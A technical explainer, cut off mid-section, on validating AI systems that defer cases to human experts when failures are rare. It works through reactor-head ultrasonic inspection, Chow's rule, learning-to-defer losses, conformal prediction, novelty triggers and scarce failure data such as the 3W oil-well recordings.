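# Validating AI systems that defer to human experts when failures are rare

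## What is a system that defers to experts, and where are failures scarce?

A system that defers to experts pairs a trained model with a human specialist. The model decides the cases it can decide reliably and passes the rest to the specialist, which is called deferral. Engineers want such systems for work where nearly every case is harmless but the rare exception is dangerous, such as inspecting nuclear reactor heads.

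The head is the thick steel lid of a pressurized water reactor. Between 60 and 80 metal tubes pass through openings in it, called penetrations, and heat and pressure can crack the metal there. While the reactor is shut down, technicians run an ultrasonic probe over the inside of each penetration, and an analyst reads the echoes. One head yields the equivalent of about four miles of data, according to *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), an article in the journal of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation. About a quarter of an inch of it deserves a closer look, or roughly one part in a million. The same article cites an estimate of 90 minutes of reading per penetration, so a whole head takes about 90 to 120 hours, in shifts around the clock.

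People do this imperfectly. In *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, Sanquist and Harrison (2021) looked at operating experience from two American plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, which suggested that human factors had contributed to missed flaws. Those flaws were clearly visible when reviewers went back to the recordings. Such flaws can matter a great deal. In the early 2000s, according to EPRI Journal, routine inspections found failures in a head penetration at one plant and in a weld at another, and regulators ordered expedited inspections of parts made from the same nickel-based alloys.

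### The parts of the system

The *model* is the learned part. It takes a case, such as one record of ultrasonic data, and returns an answer or a score. The *deferral rule* decides whether the model's answer stands or a human takes the case. The *expert* is that human, who may have information about the case that the model lacks. The *joint system* is the model, the rule and the expert together, and safety depends on their combined result.

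Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put this combined result into one formula. Let $x$ be a case, $y$ its true state, $h(x)$ the model's answer and $m$ the expert's. The deferral rule $r(x)$ equals 1 when the case goes to the expert and 0 when the model keeps it. The expected loss of the joint system is then

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbb{1}_{r(x)=0}\;+\;\ell_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbb{1}_{r(x)=1}\,\big]$$

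where $\ell$ is the cost of the model's answer and $\ell_{\mathrm{exp}}$ the cost of the expert's, which can include the expert's time. For any single case only one of the two terms counts. If the model keeps a case, the expert's skill does nothing for it.

In deferral, either the system or the human expert makes each decision, unlike in ordinary computer assistance. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces learning to defer back to 2018 work by Madras and colleagues, and contrasts it with systems where the human makes every decision and the algorithm only controls what information the human sees. Inspection tools often fall between the two and fit neither description well.

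### Two-sided deferral and one-sided screening

In two-sided deferral, the model can declare a failure, declare that there is none, or hand the case to a human expert. A "failure" is whatever the inspection looks for, including a flaw that could lead to a breakdown. A simple way to build such a system is to set two thresholds on the model's score. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a scheme of this kind for breast screening. The software dismisses mammograms with very low scores, recalls patients whose scores are very high, and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

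A model with more than two possible answers can work on the same principle. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a classifier for defects on industrial surfaces that sends an image to a person when its confidence is below 0.90 or its top two answers are within 0.10 of each other. Of 270 test images, 237 (88%) went to human review, including both that the model got wrong. That is encouraging, but two errors are very few to judge by, and sending so many images to review saves little labour.

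In one-sided screening, the model may clear a case or hand it to an expert, but it may never declare a failure by itself. In medicine this is called a "rule-out" device. The reverse arrangement also exists. Mozannar and Sontag mention content moderation on online platforms, where an algorithm removes the easily detectable violations and human moderators screen everything else.

Guidance documents and published trials suggest that most industrial inspection tools that defer are one-sided, either clearing a case or handing it to a person, though this is not based on a count of tools. An EPRI technical brief from October 2022 describes a model that marks regions of the data for review and leaves the verdict on each to a qualified inspector. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant et al., 2025) reports that current nuclear research and development concentrates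 on assisted analysis rather than fully automated examination. In radiography, ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021) covers software that helps an operator and excludes applications in which no human reviews the results. The US Air Force Research Laboratory also reports success from keeping inspectors in the loop, in an account on the website of ICAF, an international committee on aeronautical fatigue. However, *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic et al., 2025) describes industrial adoption of AI-based analysis as limited and attributes this to problems of trust and the opacity of the models.

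"Assisted" covers quite different divisions of labour, though. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), guidance from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, distinguishes four:

1. A human analyses all the data and the model checks it independently afterwards.
2. A human analyses all the data while the model draws attention to suspicious areas.
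3. The human analyses only the areas that the model has marked.
4. The model works alone.

Only the third is one-sided screening. In the first two, a human still looks at everything and can catch a flaw that the model misses.

The reassurance that the inspector makes the final call, which often accompanies such tools, is accurate only for cases the model hands over. EPRI gives this reassurance in its brief, and Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE*, written for marine, offshore and other industries, likewise leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified people and organisations. But in a cleared case, one that the model treats as free of failure and no expert examines, the model has made the final call, whoever carries the formal responsibility. ENIQ says more directly that in the third arrangement the model takes over responsibility for the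 areas it leaves unmarked. It therefore wants qualification, the formal test a method must pass before anyone relies on it, to concentrate on whether the model detects and locates flaws.

### An example in numbers

Suppose an inspection produces 100,000 records, 20 of which contain a failure. The model, working as a one-sided screen, hands the expert 3,000 records that include 19 of the failures, and the expert finds 18 of those. These numbers are invented, but the share of data handed over is in line with the average of about 3% that EPRI Journal gives for the reactor-head field trials.

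| | Records | With a failure | Free of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 20 | 99,980 |
| Handed over | 3,000 | 19 | 2,981 |
| Cleared | 97,000 | 1 | 96,999 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that contain a failure, here 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. The *deferral rate* is the share of all cases that the system hands over, here 3%. In inspection documents, these cases are "flagged" and the deferral rate is the "flag rate".

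The *miss rate* is the share of real failures that go undetected, and it needs an owner. The model cleared one failure in 20, a miss rate of 5%. The expert overlooked one of the 19 that arrived, or 5.3%. The joint system lost two of 20, which is 10%. Detection multiplies along the chain:

$$\frac{19}{20}\times\frac{18}{19}=\frac{18}{20}=90\%$$

The joint system therefore can't do better than the model's result. Even with an expert who never made a mistake, it would reach only 95%, because the expert would never see the twentieth failure.

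The *false-alarm rate* is the share of failure-free cases that someone reports as failures. The example so far leaves it open, since handing a case over is a request for a look and not yet a report. Say the expert wrongly reports 30 of the 2,981 failure-free records. The joint false-alarm rate is then 30 in 99,980, about 0.03%, while the expert's own rate on the handed-over pile is 1%. (Inspectors say "false calls". ASTM's list of definitions divides them by all opportunities, failures included, while its worked formula divides by the failure-free ones. With failures this rare the two versions barely differ.)

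Simple accuracy is a useless measure here. A system that cleared all 100,000 records without looking would miss all 20 failures and still be right 99.98% of the time. The joint system misses only two failures but raises 30 false alarms, so its 32 errors give it a lower score. The formula above produces the same absurd ranking if it weights all errors equally. To rank the systems sensibly, it must give a missed failure more weight than a false alarm, and in a reactor head a missed failure is far more serious.

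The screen's value depends on how many failures the expert would have found by reading all 100,000 records, which the example does not include. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) describes the trade-off for mammography, where a rule-out device can spare some healthy women a false recall but may also remove a cancer from review. Researchers often estimate the balance by applying the device to old readings, assuming that radiologists would read the remaining images exactly as they did before. Under that assumption, a device that only removes cases can never raise the number of failures found. The industrial argument for screening therefore holds only if the assumption is false. EPRI expects inspectors to miss less when they are fresher and look only at suspicious records. If fatigue would have limited the expert to 17 failures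 in the full set, then finding 18 with the screen is a gain, even though the model cleared one failure. If the expert would have found 19, the screen still saves a great deal of reading, but the expert finds one fewer failure.

### What scarcity does to such a system

Twenty failures give a model little to learn from, particularly when they do not resemble one another. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that existing methods have difficulty recognising such inputs. Deferral depends on recognising them. A flaw of an unfamiliar shape most needs an expert, but the model may clear it with a confident score.

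Twenty failures are also few to test on. Each missed failure adds five percentage points to the measured miss rate, so a model that misses 5% and one that misses 10% differ by a single flaw. Safety engineers are used to much finer distinctions. The National Academies' committee contrasts a 5% error rate, which is excellent on the ImageNet picture benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that standards require of critical subsystems. The first rate is per picture and the second is normally per hour of operation, but this difference doesn't undermine the committee's conclusion that statistical learning alone will not close the gap.

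The operator of the example system also gets no feedback on the failures that the model clears, because nobody sees them. The operator does not have the table above, only a log of 3,000 handed-over records, 18 confirmed failures and some false alarms. The log would be the same if the model had cleared 21 failures instead of one, in which case the joint system would have missed 22 out of 40. Random spot checks are of limited help. With one failure among the 97,000 cleared records, an auditor who drew 1,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

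Reactor heads are an extreme instance, but other fields have the same combination of rare failures and costly misses:

- In aviation, crews repair cracks and corrosion as soon as they find them and often act before any flaw appears, which leaves few recordings of flaws, according to ASNT's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Analyze Data in Aviation-based NDE?*, an article from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing.
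- In mass manufacturing the share of anomalous products can easily fall below 1%, as *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) notes, and that leaves a classifier very few faulty examples.
- In breast screening nearly all the women who attend are healthy, and Mastrianni and colleagues could draw on three sets of mammography data with both radiologists' and software scores, a kind of paired evidence that is useful where industry has none.

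## How does the system decide which cases to hand over?

The simplest deferral rule works out what each possible action would cost on average and takes the cheapest. It goes by the name of Chow's rule, after papers from 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state it for a finished model with an expert behind it. The system should hand over case $x$ when

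$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{model}}-\ell_{\text{expert}}\mid x\big]\;\ge\;c$$

where the two $\ell$ terms are the losses from the model's answer and from the expert's, and $c$ is the fixed price of a review. In other words, a review is worth buying when it saves at least what it costs.

### Chow's rule with numbers

In the earlier example of 100,000 inspection records, suppose that a missed failure costs 1,000 units, a false alarm 10 and an expert review 1. If a record has probability $p$ of containing a failure, clearing it costs $1000p$ on average, and declaring a failure costs $10(1-p)$. Handing the record to an expert who never errs costs 1, whatever $p$ is.

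Clearing a case has a higher expected loss than a review when $1000p>1$, that is, when $p$ is above 0.1%. Declaring a failure does too when $10(1-p)>1$, that is, when $p$ is below 90%. So with a perfect expert, the system should hand over every case with $p$ between 0.1% and 90%.

Now let the expert miss 5% of failures, while still raising no false alarms. A handed-over record then costs $1+50p$, and the limits become

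$$1000p>1+50p\iff p>\tfrac{1}{950}\approx 0.105\%,\qquad 10(1-p)>1+50p\iff p<\tfrac{9}{60}=15\%$$

| Probability of failure | Clear | Declare a failure | Hand over, perfect expert | Hand over, expert misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.20 | 10.00 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5% | 5.00 | 9.95 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 100 | 9.00 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 50% | 500 | 5.00 | 1 | 26.00 |
| 95% | 950 | 0.50 | 1 | 48.50 |

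Expert error hardly changes the lower limit. Even an expert who missed half of all failures would only raise it to 0.2%. The upper limit falls sharply, because a false alarm does so little harm compared with a miss that the system does better to declare a likely failure itself than to let a fallible expert dismiss it. A one-sided screen cannot declare failures, so it has to hand over a record with a 50% chance of failure, at an expected loss of 26 units instead of the 5 from declaring a failure. This is a reason to have a second reader check a very high score before anyone dismisses it. With two readers whose errors were independent, either of whom could raise the alarm, the expected loss would fall to about 3.3 units.

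### Why 20 failures cannot support the threshold

All of this assumes that $p$ is known. A trained model produces a score, which can stand in for $p$ only if the model has good calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in a thousand records with a score of 0.1% should contain a failure. At the prices above, calibration matters most for a screen around this score, because the decision changes there.

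Suppose 2,000 of the records have scores close to 0.1% and two of them turn out to contain failures. The observed failure rate matches the scores, but at 95% confidence it is compatible with any true rate from about 0.012% to 0.36%. At the bottom of that range, reviewing a record costs about eight times as much as clearing it. At the top, clearing costs about three times as much as reviewing. The operator therefore cannot tell from these data whether to review the records or clear them.

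To estimate the failure rate among records with scores near 0.1% to within a fifth of its true value, an engineer would need roughly 100 failures from that group, which would take about 100,000 records. The whole inspection has 20 failures, and if the model works well, most of them have far higher scores. The engineer would also need to know the true state of the cleared records, but nobody examines those.

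An operator can avoid this problem by fixing the deferral rate instead of the probability threshold, such as by handing over the 3% of records with the highest scores. This only requires the model to rank the records correctly, but nobody then knows whether the records just below the cutoff were worth reviewing.

### Learning where the expert is weak

The calculation above assumed the expert has the same miss rate on every record. Real experts are better at some cases than at others, and a rule that ignores this can hand over the wrong ones. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017; dated 2018 in later papers) illustrates this with a model that detects melanoma. The model is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so a rule based only on its confidence would send those to a doctor. If the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should answer even though its confidence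 is low.

They instead train the deferral rule on the combined loss of model and expert, using records of what experts decided. They prove that the older approach, with a constant penalty for declining to answer, is the special case in which the expert does equally well on every example. The simpler of their two designs uses the two-threshold scheme described earlier. In the other, a neural network computes the probability of deferral from both the case and the score, so it can learn which kinds of cases the expert handles well or badly. Accuracy and fairness improved in their experiments, but the decision-makers were simulated because real decision records were hard to obtain.

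Mozannar and Sontag objected that this training loss is not consistent. A consistent loss is one whose minimum gives the same decisions as the minimum of the true loss, if data and model flexibility are unlimited. The distinction matters because the true loss counts errors in whole steps, which makes it very hard to minimise directly, so engineers minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. The network produces a score $g_k$ for each of the ordinary answers and a score $g_\perp$ for handing over. For a training case with true answer $y$ and expert answer $m$, the loss is

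$$L_{CE}=-\log\frac{e^{g_y(x)}}{\sum_{k}e^{g_k(x)}+e^{g_\perp(x)}}\;-\;\mathbb{1}_{m=y}\,\log\frac{e^{g_\perp(x)}}{\sum_{k}e^{g_k(x)}+e^{g_\perp(x)}}$$

The first term pushes up the score of the true answer. The second pushes up the deferral score, but only on cases the expert got right. In use, the system hands a case over when $g_\perp$ is at least as high as every other score. With enough data this amounts to handing over whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model:

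$$\Pr(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k \Pr(y=k\mid x)$$

Handing over a case only when the expert is more likely to be right is the wrong test when failures are rare and costly, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equal. Suppose the expert misses 5% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless records. For a record with failure probability $p$, the expert is right with probability $0.99-0.04p$, and a model that clears the record is right with probability $1-p$. The expert is more likely to be right only when $p$ exceeds about 1.04%, which is ten times the threshold based on costs. Under this test, a record with a 0.5% chance of failure would stay with the model, at an average cost of 5 units, compared with about 1.35 for a review.

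Mozannar and Sontag also give a version for unequal costs. It weights each action $i$ by how much cheaper it is than the worst action available for that case:

$$\tilde L_{CE}=-\sum_i\Big(\max_j c(j)-c(i)\Big)\log\frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{g_k(x)}}$$

With the prices above, a failure that the expert caught has weights of 0 for clearing, 1,000 for declaring and 999 for handing over. A harmless record that the expert judged correctly has weights of 10, 0 and 9. Each failure therefore weighs about as much as 105 harmless records. If the expert judged everything correctly, the 20 failures would make up about 2% of the total weight, although they are only 0.02% of the records. The weights set the right priorities but add no information, so the network still has only 20 examples from which to learn about failures and the expert's weak spots. If the expert overlooked one of the 20, the network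 has a single example of a miss, which becomes a poor guide if the expert's accuracy changes.

A separate argument favours training the model and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases and a model that can only draw a straight boundary. The expert handles the larger group perfectly. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and separates the classes in neither. Joint training leaves the larger group to the expert, so the model can fit the smaller one well. However, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that a jointly trained model is weakest on the cases it would normally hand over, which it must decide itself if the experts become unavailable. For safety-critical inspection, this seems a strong reason to prefer a model that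 can work without experts, particularly as a modern network is far more flexible than the straight-boundary model in the example.

### When the estimate of the expert exceeds 100%

Mozannar and Sontag's loss can lead to good decisions and still give nonsensical probabilities. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, looked at what the trained network implies about the expert. If $p_\perp$ is the share of the total that the network assigns to deferral, the implied probability that the expert is right is

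$$\hat p_m=\frac{p_\perp}{1-p_\perp}$$

This estimate exceeds 1 when $p_\perp$ is above one half, and nothing in the training prevents that. Verma and Nalisnick tested the estimate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the classes and 20% of the time on the rest. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped those values at 1, the estimates were off by 7.58 percentage points on average.

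Their fix, called one-vs-all, turns the single competition between answers into separate yes-or-no questions. One of these is whether the expert will be right, with the probability

$$\hat p_m=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g_\perp(x)}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss remains consistent, and the average error in the same experiment fell to 3.01 points. That is a real improvement, but an error of three points is still coarse when decisions depend on tenths of a percent. Verma and Nalisnick themselves warn that one-vs-all classifiers may falter when data are scarce or the classes severely imbalanced, and rare failures bring both conditions at once.

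### Fitting the rule to a finished model

Another weakness appears when each review has a fixed price, as it does in any real inspection. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that both losses then underfit, meaning the model does worse even on its own training data. The fixed price $c_0$ adds a term that gives every possible answer some credit, right or wrong. For a case with a certain true answer that the expert gets wrong, the best attainable gap between the right answer's probability and a wrong one's is $1/(1+Lc_0)$, where $L$ is the number of answers. With $c_0=0.1$, the gap is 0.83 for two answers but only 0.09 for 100, small enough that a model trained on limited data can easily rank a wrong answer above the right one. An inspection model that only separates failures from harmless records should therefore underfit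 much less than the 100-class image model they tested.

Narasimhan and colleagues propose to leave the price out of the model's training altogether. The engineer trains the model as if reviews were free, and estimates the chance $\varepsilon(x)$ that the expert will be wrong. With $\pi_k(x)$ for the model's probability of answer $k$, the model keeps a case only if

$$1-\max_k \pi_k(x)\;<\;\varepsilon(x)+c_0$$

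Only this last comparison uses the price, so an operator can change the price without retraining anything. Alternatively, the engineer can train a separate deferral score on the finished model's mistakes and the costs of the expert's answers. But in the running example the model cleared one failure out of 20, so the deferral score would be trained on only one example of the mistake that matters most.

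Researchers are still repairing these losses. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) describes a later method that removes the redundant term within a single round of training, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports that merely adding redundant experts can cause underfitting. But for an inspection with two possible answers and one reader, a rule fitted after training looks more practical, because the operator can examine the model on its own and adjust the deferral rate later. Soen and colleagues' 2026 method also works on a finished model and allows such adjustments without retraining.

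### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns the model's score into a set of plausible answers, without learning a deferral rule. An engineer first takes a calibration set of cases with known answers, none of them used in training, and measures how odd each true answer looks given the model's output. A high quantile of these values becomes the cut-off. For a new case, the plausible answers are those whose oddness falls below the cut-off. They will include the true answer with a probability chosen in advance, say 99%, if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order.

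*No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses the set to decide when to defer. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system keeps the model's answer. Otherwise it sends the case to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. On two image collections with many human labellers, this method reached 99.57% and 99.40% accuracy, slightly better than either the models or the best single labeller. It also needed up to 11 times fewer queries per consulted expert than methods that concentrate on the most accurate people. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are for the guarantee level that gave the highest accuracy. Neither collection tests performance on rare classes.

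The guarantee is an average over all cases, which limits its usefulness when failures are rare. Only 20 of the 100,000 records contain a failure, but a 99% guarantee allows the set to omit the true answer for 1,000 records. A procedure that returned "no failure" as the only plausible answer for every record would satisfy even a 99.9% guarantee, while handing over nothing and missing every failure.

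An engineer can instead calibrate on failures alone, to get a guarantee for that class. With the 20 failures in the calibration set, the strictest useful guarantee is 20 in 21, or about 95%, because a new failure from the same source has a 1 in 21 chance of being odder than all of them. At that level, the cut-off depends entirely on the oddest failure on record. The guarantee also assumes that future failures resemble past ones.

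### When experts have limited time

Chow's rule treats every case separately, so it may hand over more than the experts can read. This is easy to correct with one expert and a one-sided screen. Handing over a record saves $950p-1$ units, which grows with $p$, so the expert should take the highest-scoring records until time runs out. If time runs out at records with a 0.4% chance of failure, the operator is acting as if a review cost 3.8 units instead of 1, which gives some idea of what another expert would be worth.

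Ranking cases is not enough when there are several experts. If one expert is better than all the others, a rule that assigns each case separately sends that expert every case. Alves and colleagues therefore assign cases in batches. One model estimates the probability of fraud, another estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case, and a solver then looks for the best overall assignment within everyone's capacity. Their method needs only one expert's decision per training case, whereas earlier methods for several experts assumed that every expert had judged every case.

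They tested the method on a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A screening model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier each reviewed a roughly equal share. The method matched or beat the alternatives in all six scenarios, which differed in the screening threshold and the cost of a missed fraud, and it cut misclassification costs by 8.4% on average.

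In the two scenarios where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, the estimates of who would be right ranked the analysts' decisions worse than chance, which the average hides. These scenarios matter more for inspection because their cost ratio is close to the 100 used above. In one of them, the simulated analysts missed only about 3% of the frauds that reached them, while false alarms made up 30% of their decisions. Alves and colleagues note that deferral can still help there because the classifier's own probabilities remained usable. But if models of expert accuracy fail with 2,900 decisions per analyst and a base rate of 1.1%, there is little reason to expect them to do better at 0.02%.

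Experts also spend time on the system before it goes into service, because learned deferral needs their judgments as training data. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) specifically addresses the limit on how many judgments experts can be asked for, which most earlier work leaves aside.

An operator can also buy better information for the expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) has the system choose an expert and a source of extra information together. It shows that a source is worth buying exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. Suppose a second scan costs 2 units and lowers the expert's miss rate from 5% to 1%. If the scan reduces the expected loss by $40p$, where $p$ is the record's chance of failure, it is worth buying only when $p$ is above 5%. The paper's experiments cover fact-checking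 and the purchase of sensitive personal data, so the rule can be applied to inspection more safely than the experimental results can.

### Failures that the model confidently clears

Every method so far relies on the model's score to flag a possible failure, but a new kind of failure may not raise the score. A classifier learns a boundary between the failures and the harmless records in its training data, and a record far from that boundary on the harmless side gets a score near zero, even if nothing like it appeared in training. If the model gives such a record a failure probability of 0.001%, the expected loss from clearing it appears to be a hundredth of a unit, and Chow's rule clears it. A conformal set will usually contain only "no failure". Knowing more about the expert doesn't help either, because the expert never sees the record.

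The usual remedy is a second trigger that ignores the predicted answer and measures how unfamiliar the input is. A simple version estimates how dense the training data are around a new record and hands the record over if there are almost no data nearby, whatever the failure score. Like the detectors trained only on normal data, which a later section describes, this trigger needs no examples of failures.

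*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024), a master's thesis on fraud detection, describes a deferral system that first checks whether a case is familiar, using a density-based version of conformal prediction. The system applies learned deferral to familiar cases and sends unfamiliar ones straight to human experts. An alternative design reduces the model's confidence in sparsely covered regions and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Pearson reports that both designs outperform existing methods, particularly when the data change over time. However, the tests simulate change by adding noise to the data, and a new type of crack may not look like noise.

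More recent evidence is less encouraging. Bary and colleagues' system can produce an empty set, which might serve as a warning that no known answer fits, but they configured two of their three scoring rules to prevent this. Even without that restriction, the system would not produce an empty set for a new failure that the model confidently classifies as normal.

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) studied when it helps to let a system act only on its most confident predictions. Raising the confidence threshold steadily improves accuracy only if the model is never more accurate on one band of cases than on the cases with higher confidence. A new failure type that the model confidently clears can break this condition among the most confident predictions. Doku sensibly recommends checking the condition on held-out data, but that data will not contain a failure type that nobody has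 recorded.

Doku's experiments also suggest that the right signal depends on the source of the uncertainty. Counting observations was a reliable guide when the system had too few of them. When film preferences drifted over time, the same counts did no better than abstaining at random, and a stricter threshold made accuracy worse in three places. Using disagreement between several models, or how recent the data were, reduced those three places to one or two. Doku also trained classifiers to recognise "exceptions", cases where an earlier model had made large errors. Their score for ranking exceptions above ordinary cases (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.71 in training to 0.61 or 0.62 on new data. This is a serious warning against training a second trigger on an earlier model's errors. It is weaker evidence against density-based triggers, which Doku did not test in this way, and film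 ratings are very different from ultrasonic echoes.

Even a good novelty trigger takes up expert time, because most unusual records are harmless. Suppose it hands over an extra 1% of the 100,000 records. The reviews cost 1,000 units, and each failure among them saves 950 if the expert catches 95% of failures. The trigger therefore has to hand over slightly more than one failure per inspection to break even. In the running example the model cleared only one failure, so the trigger would lose money even if it always handed that one over. If a missed failure cost more, which seems realistic for a reactor head, the trigger would break even with far fewer failures.

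That calculation needs the trigger's catch rate, which is the hardest number to obtain. The 99,980 harmless records are plenty for setting the trigger's false alarm rate, but they can't be used to estimate how many new failures it would catch. A flaw whose echo closely resembles that of sound metal would get past the novelty check as easily as it got past the model.

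## Why are there too few failures to train on?

Well-built equipment seldom fails, and its owners often replace parts before they fail. The failures that do happen may have little in common, their records may be wrong or vague, and other companies may not share their failure data. These causes often occur together, but they are worth separating because collecting more data helps with some and hardly at all with others.

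### Twelve years of oil wells

Petrobras, Brazil's state-owned oil company, publishes 3W, a collection of recordings from offshore oil wells. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. Each recording has one reading per second from instruments such as pressure and temperature gauges, and experts have labelled the stretches where something went wrong. The 1,119 real recordings come from 42 wells and date from mid-2011 to mid-2023. Of these, 594 show normal operation and 343 show flow instability, a disturbance that can grow into something worse. The remaining 182 cover the eight other kinds of event. The collection also has recordings that engineers simulated and a few that experts drew by hand.

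| Type of event | Real, 2019 version | Real, current version | Simulated | Hand-drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 597 | 594 | 0 | 0 |
| Abrupt increase of water and sediment | 5 | 4 | 114 | 10 |
| Unprompted closure of the downhole safety valve | 22 | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Severe slugging (violent surges in flow) | 32 | 32 | 74 | 0 |
| Flow instability | 344 | 343 | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid productivity loss | 12 | 11 | 439 | 0 |
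| Quick restriction in the production choke | 6 | 6 | 215 | 0 |
| Scaling in the production choke | 4 | 36 | 0 | 10 |
| Hydrate in the production line | 3 | 14 | 81 | 0 |
| Hydrate in the service line | 0 | 57 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 1,025 | 1,119 | 1,089 | 20 |

Engineers design wells to make such events rare, and they have almost eliminated some kinds. Only four usable recordings from a twelve-year period show an abrupt increase of water and sediment, and only six show a quick restriction in the choke, the valve that regulates a well's output.

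Adding wells did not produce more recordings of these two. Petrobras increased the number of wells from 21 to 42 between the two versions, but the only rows of the table that grew were scaling and the two hydrate blockages, which gained 100 real recordings between them. An operator who keeps collecting data may get many more examples of the failures that were already easiest to find.

The table can't be used to work out a base rate because experts chose which recordings to include, and the readings total less than two and a half years, a small part of the data that 42 wells produce in twelve years.

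### Parts that never get to fail

Preventive maintenance, as in aviation, prevents failures that would otherwise be recorded. Nobody can count the failures it prevented, but one sign of its effect is that researchers deliberately wear parts out to study damage. Paderborn University in Germany ran bearings in accelerated lifetime tests until they were damaged. According to *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025), this produced 14 bearings with natural damage, and the university published data on them alongside 12 with artificial damage and 6 healthy ones.

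Suppose a plant has 1,000 bearings and replaces them at an age by which 2% have failed. It gets records of 20 failures and of 980 bearings that were replaced before they failed. The 20 failures may be misleading, because early failures are more likely to result from a bad fitting or a manufacturing fault. The slow wear that would eventually have destroyed the other 980 hardly appears in the data.

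### Doubtful labels and private archives

A recorded failure is only useful if someone knows what it shows. In 3W, about four million readings (5.26%) have no label for whether the well was in trouble. The engineers took the data from company archives without verifying that each series came from the right sensor or that the units were correct. Experts reviewed the labels for the current version, and the number of real examples of abrupt water-and-sediment events fell from five to four, though the review may not be the reason.

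Petrobras released 3W in 2019 because there were no suitable public data on such events. *Unlocking Data-driven Solutions for Oil Wells Monitoring*, a post by the dataset's makers on a Springer Nature website, argues that rare events become less rare when several operators pool their labelled records. That is surely right in principle, at least for operators with similar wells, but six years after the first release, all the real recordings still came from Petrobras's own systems.

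### Twenty failures of fifteen kinds

Sharing data and waiting longer increase the total number of failures, but the total is a poor measure of what a model can learn. If the 20 failures in the running example of 100,000 inspection records are of 15 different kinds, at least ten kinds have only one example. An engineer who trains the model on that example has none left to test whether the model recognises that kind of failure, while one who saves it for testing must test the model on a kind that was missing from its training data.

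There is a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, of the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not yet recorded. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, $n_1$, by the total number of failures, $n$:

$$\hat P(\text{new kind})=\frac{n_1}{n}$$

With 20 failures of 15 kinds, the number of kinds seen exactly once, $n_1$, is between 10 and 14, so the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind is between 50% and 70%. If all 20 failures were of one kind, the estimate would be zero. The estimate is rough with so few failures, and it depends on how finely the engineer divides them into kinds. It also assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones. Even if a model recognised all 15 known kinds perfectly, about half of future failures could be of kinds it had not seen.

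The shortage of failures differs from ordinary class imbalance, where the rare class is small but uniform. A camera checking a production line for one type of scratch may find it on only one part in a thousand, but the scratches look much alike, so a hundred examples may be enough to train on. Industrial failures are rarely so similar. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos (2026) point out in *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption* that these failures arise from separate physical processes, such as mechanical wear, thermal stress and electrical faults, while the usual remedies for imbalance treat them as a single population.

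Variety matters even within one kind of failure. Vieira and colleagues tested this on a collection from the University of Ottawa, which has five bearings for each of four types of fault. They trained a model on one, two, three or four bearings per type while keeping the number of training samples about the same. The score rose as they added bearings. (The score is the chance that the model ranks a random recording with the fault above a random one without it, averaged over the fault types. Guessing gives 50%.)

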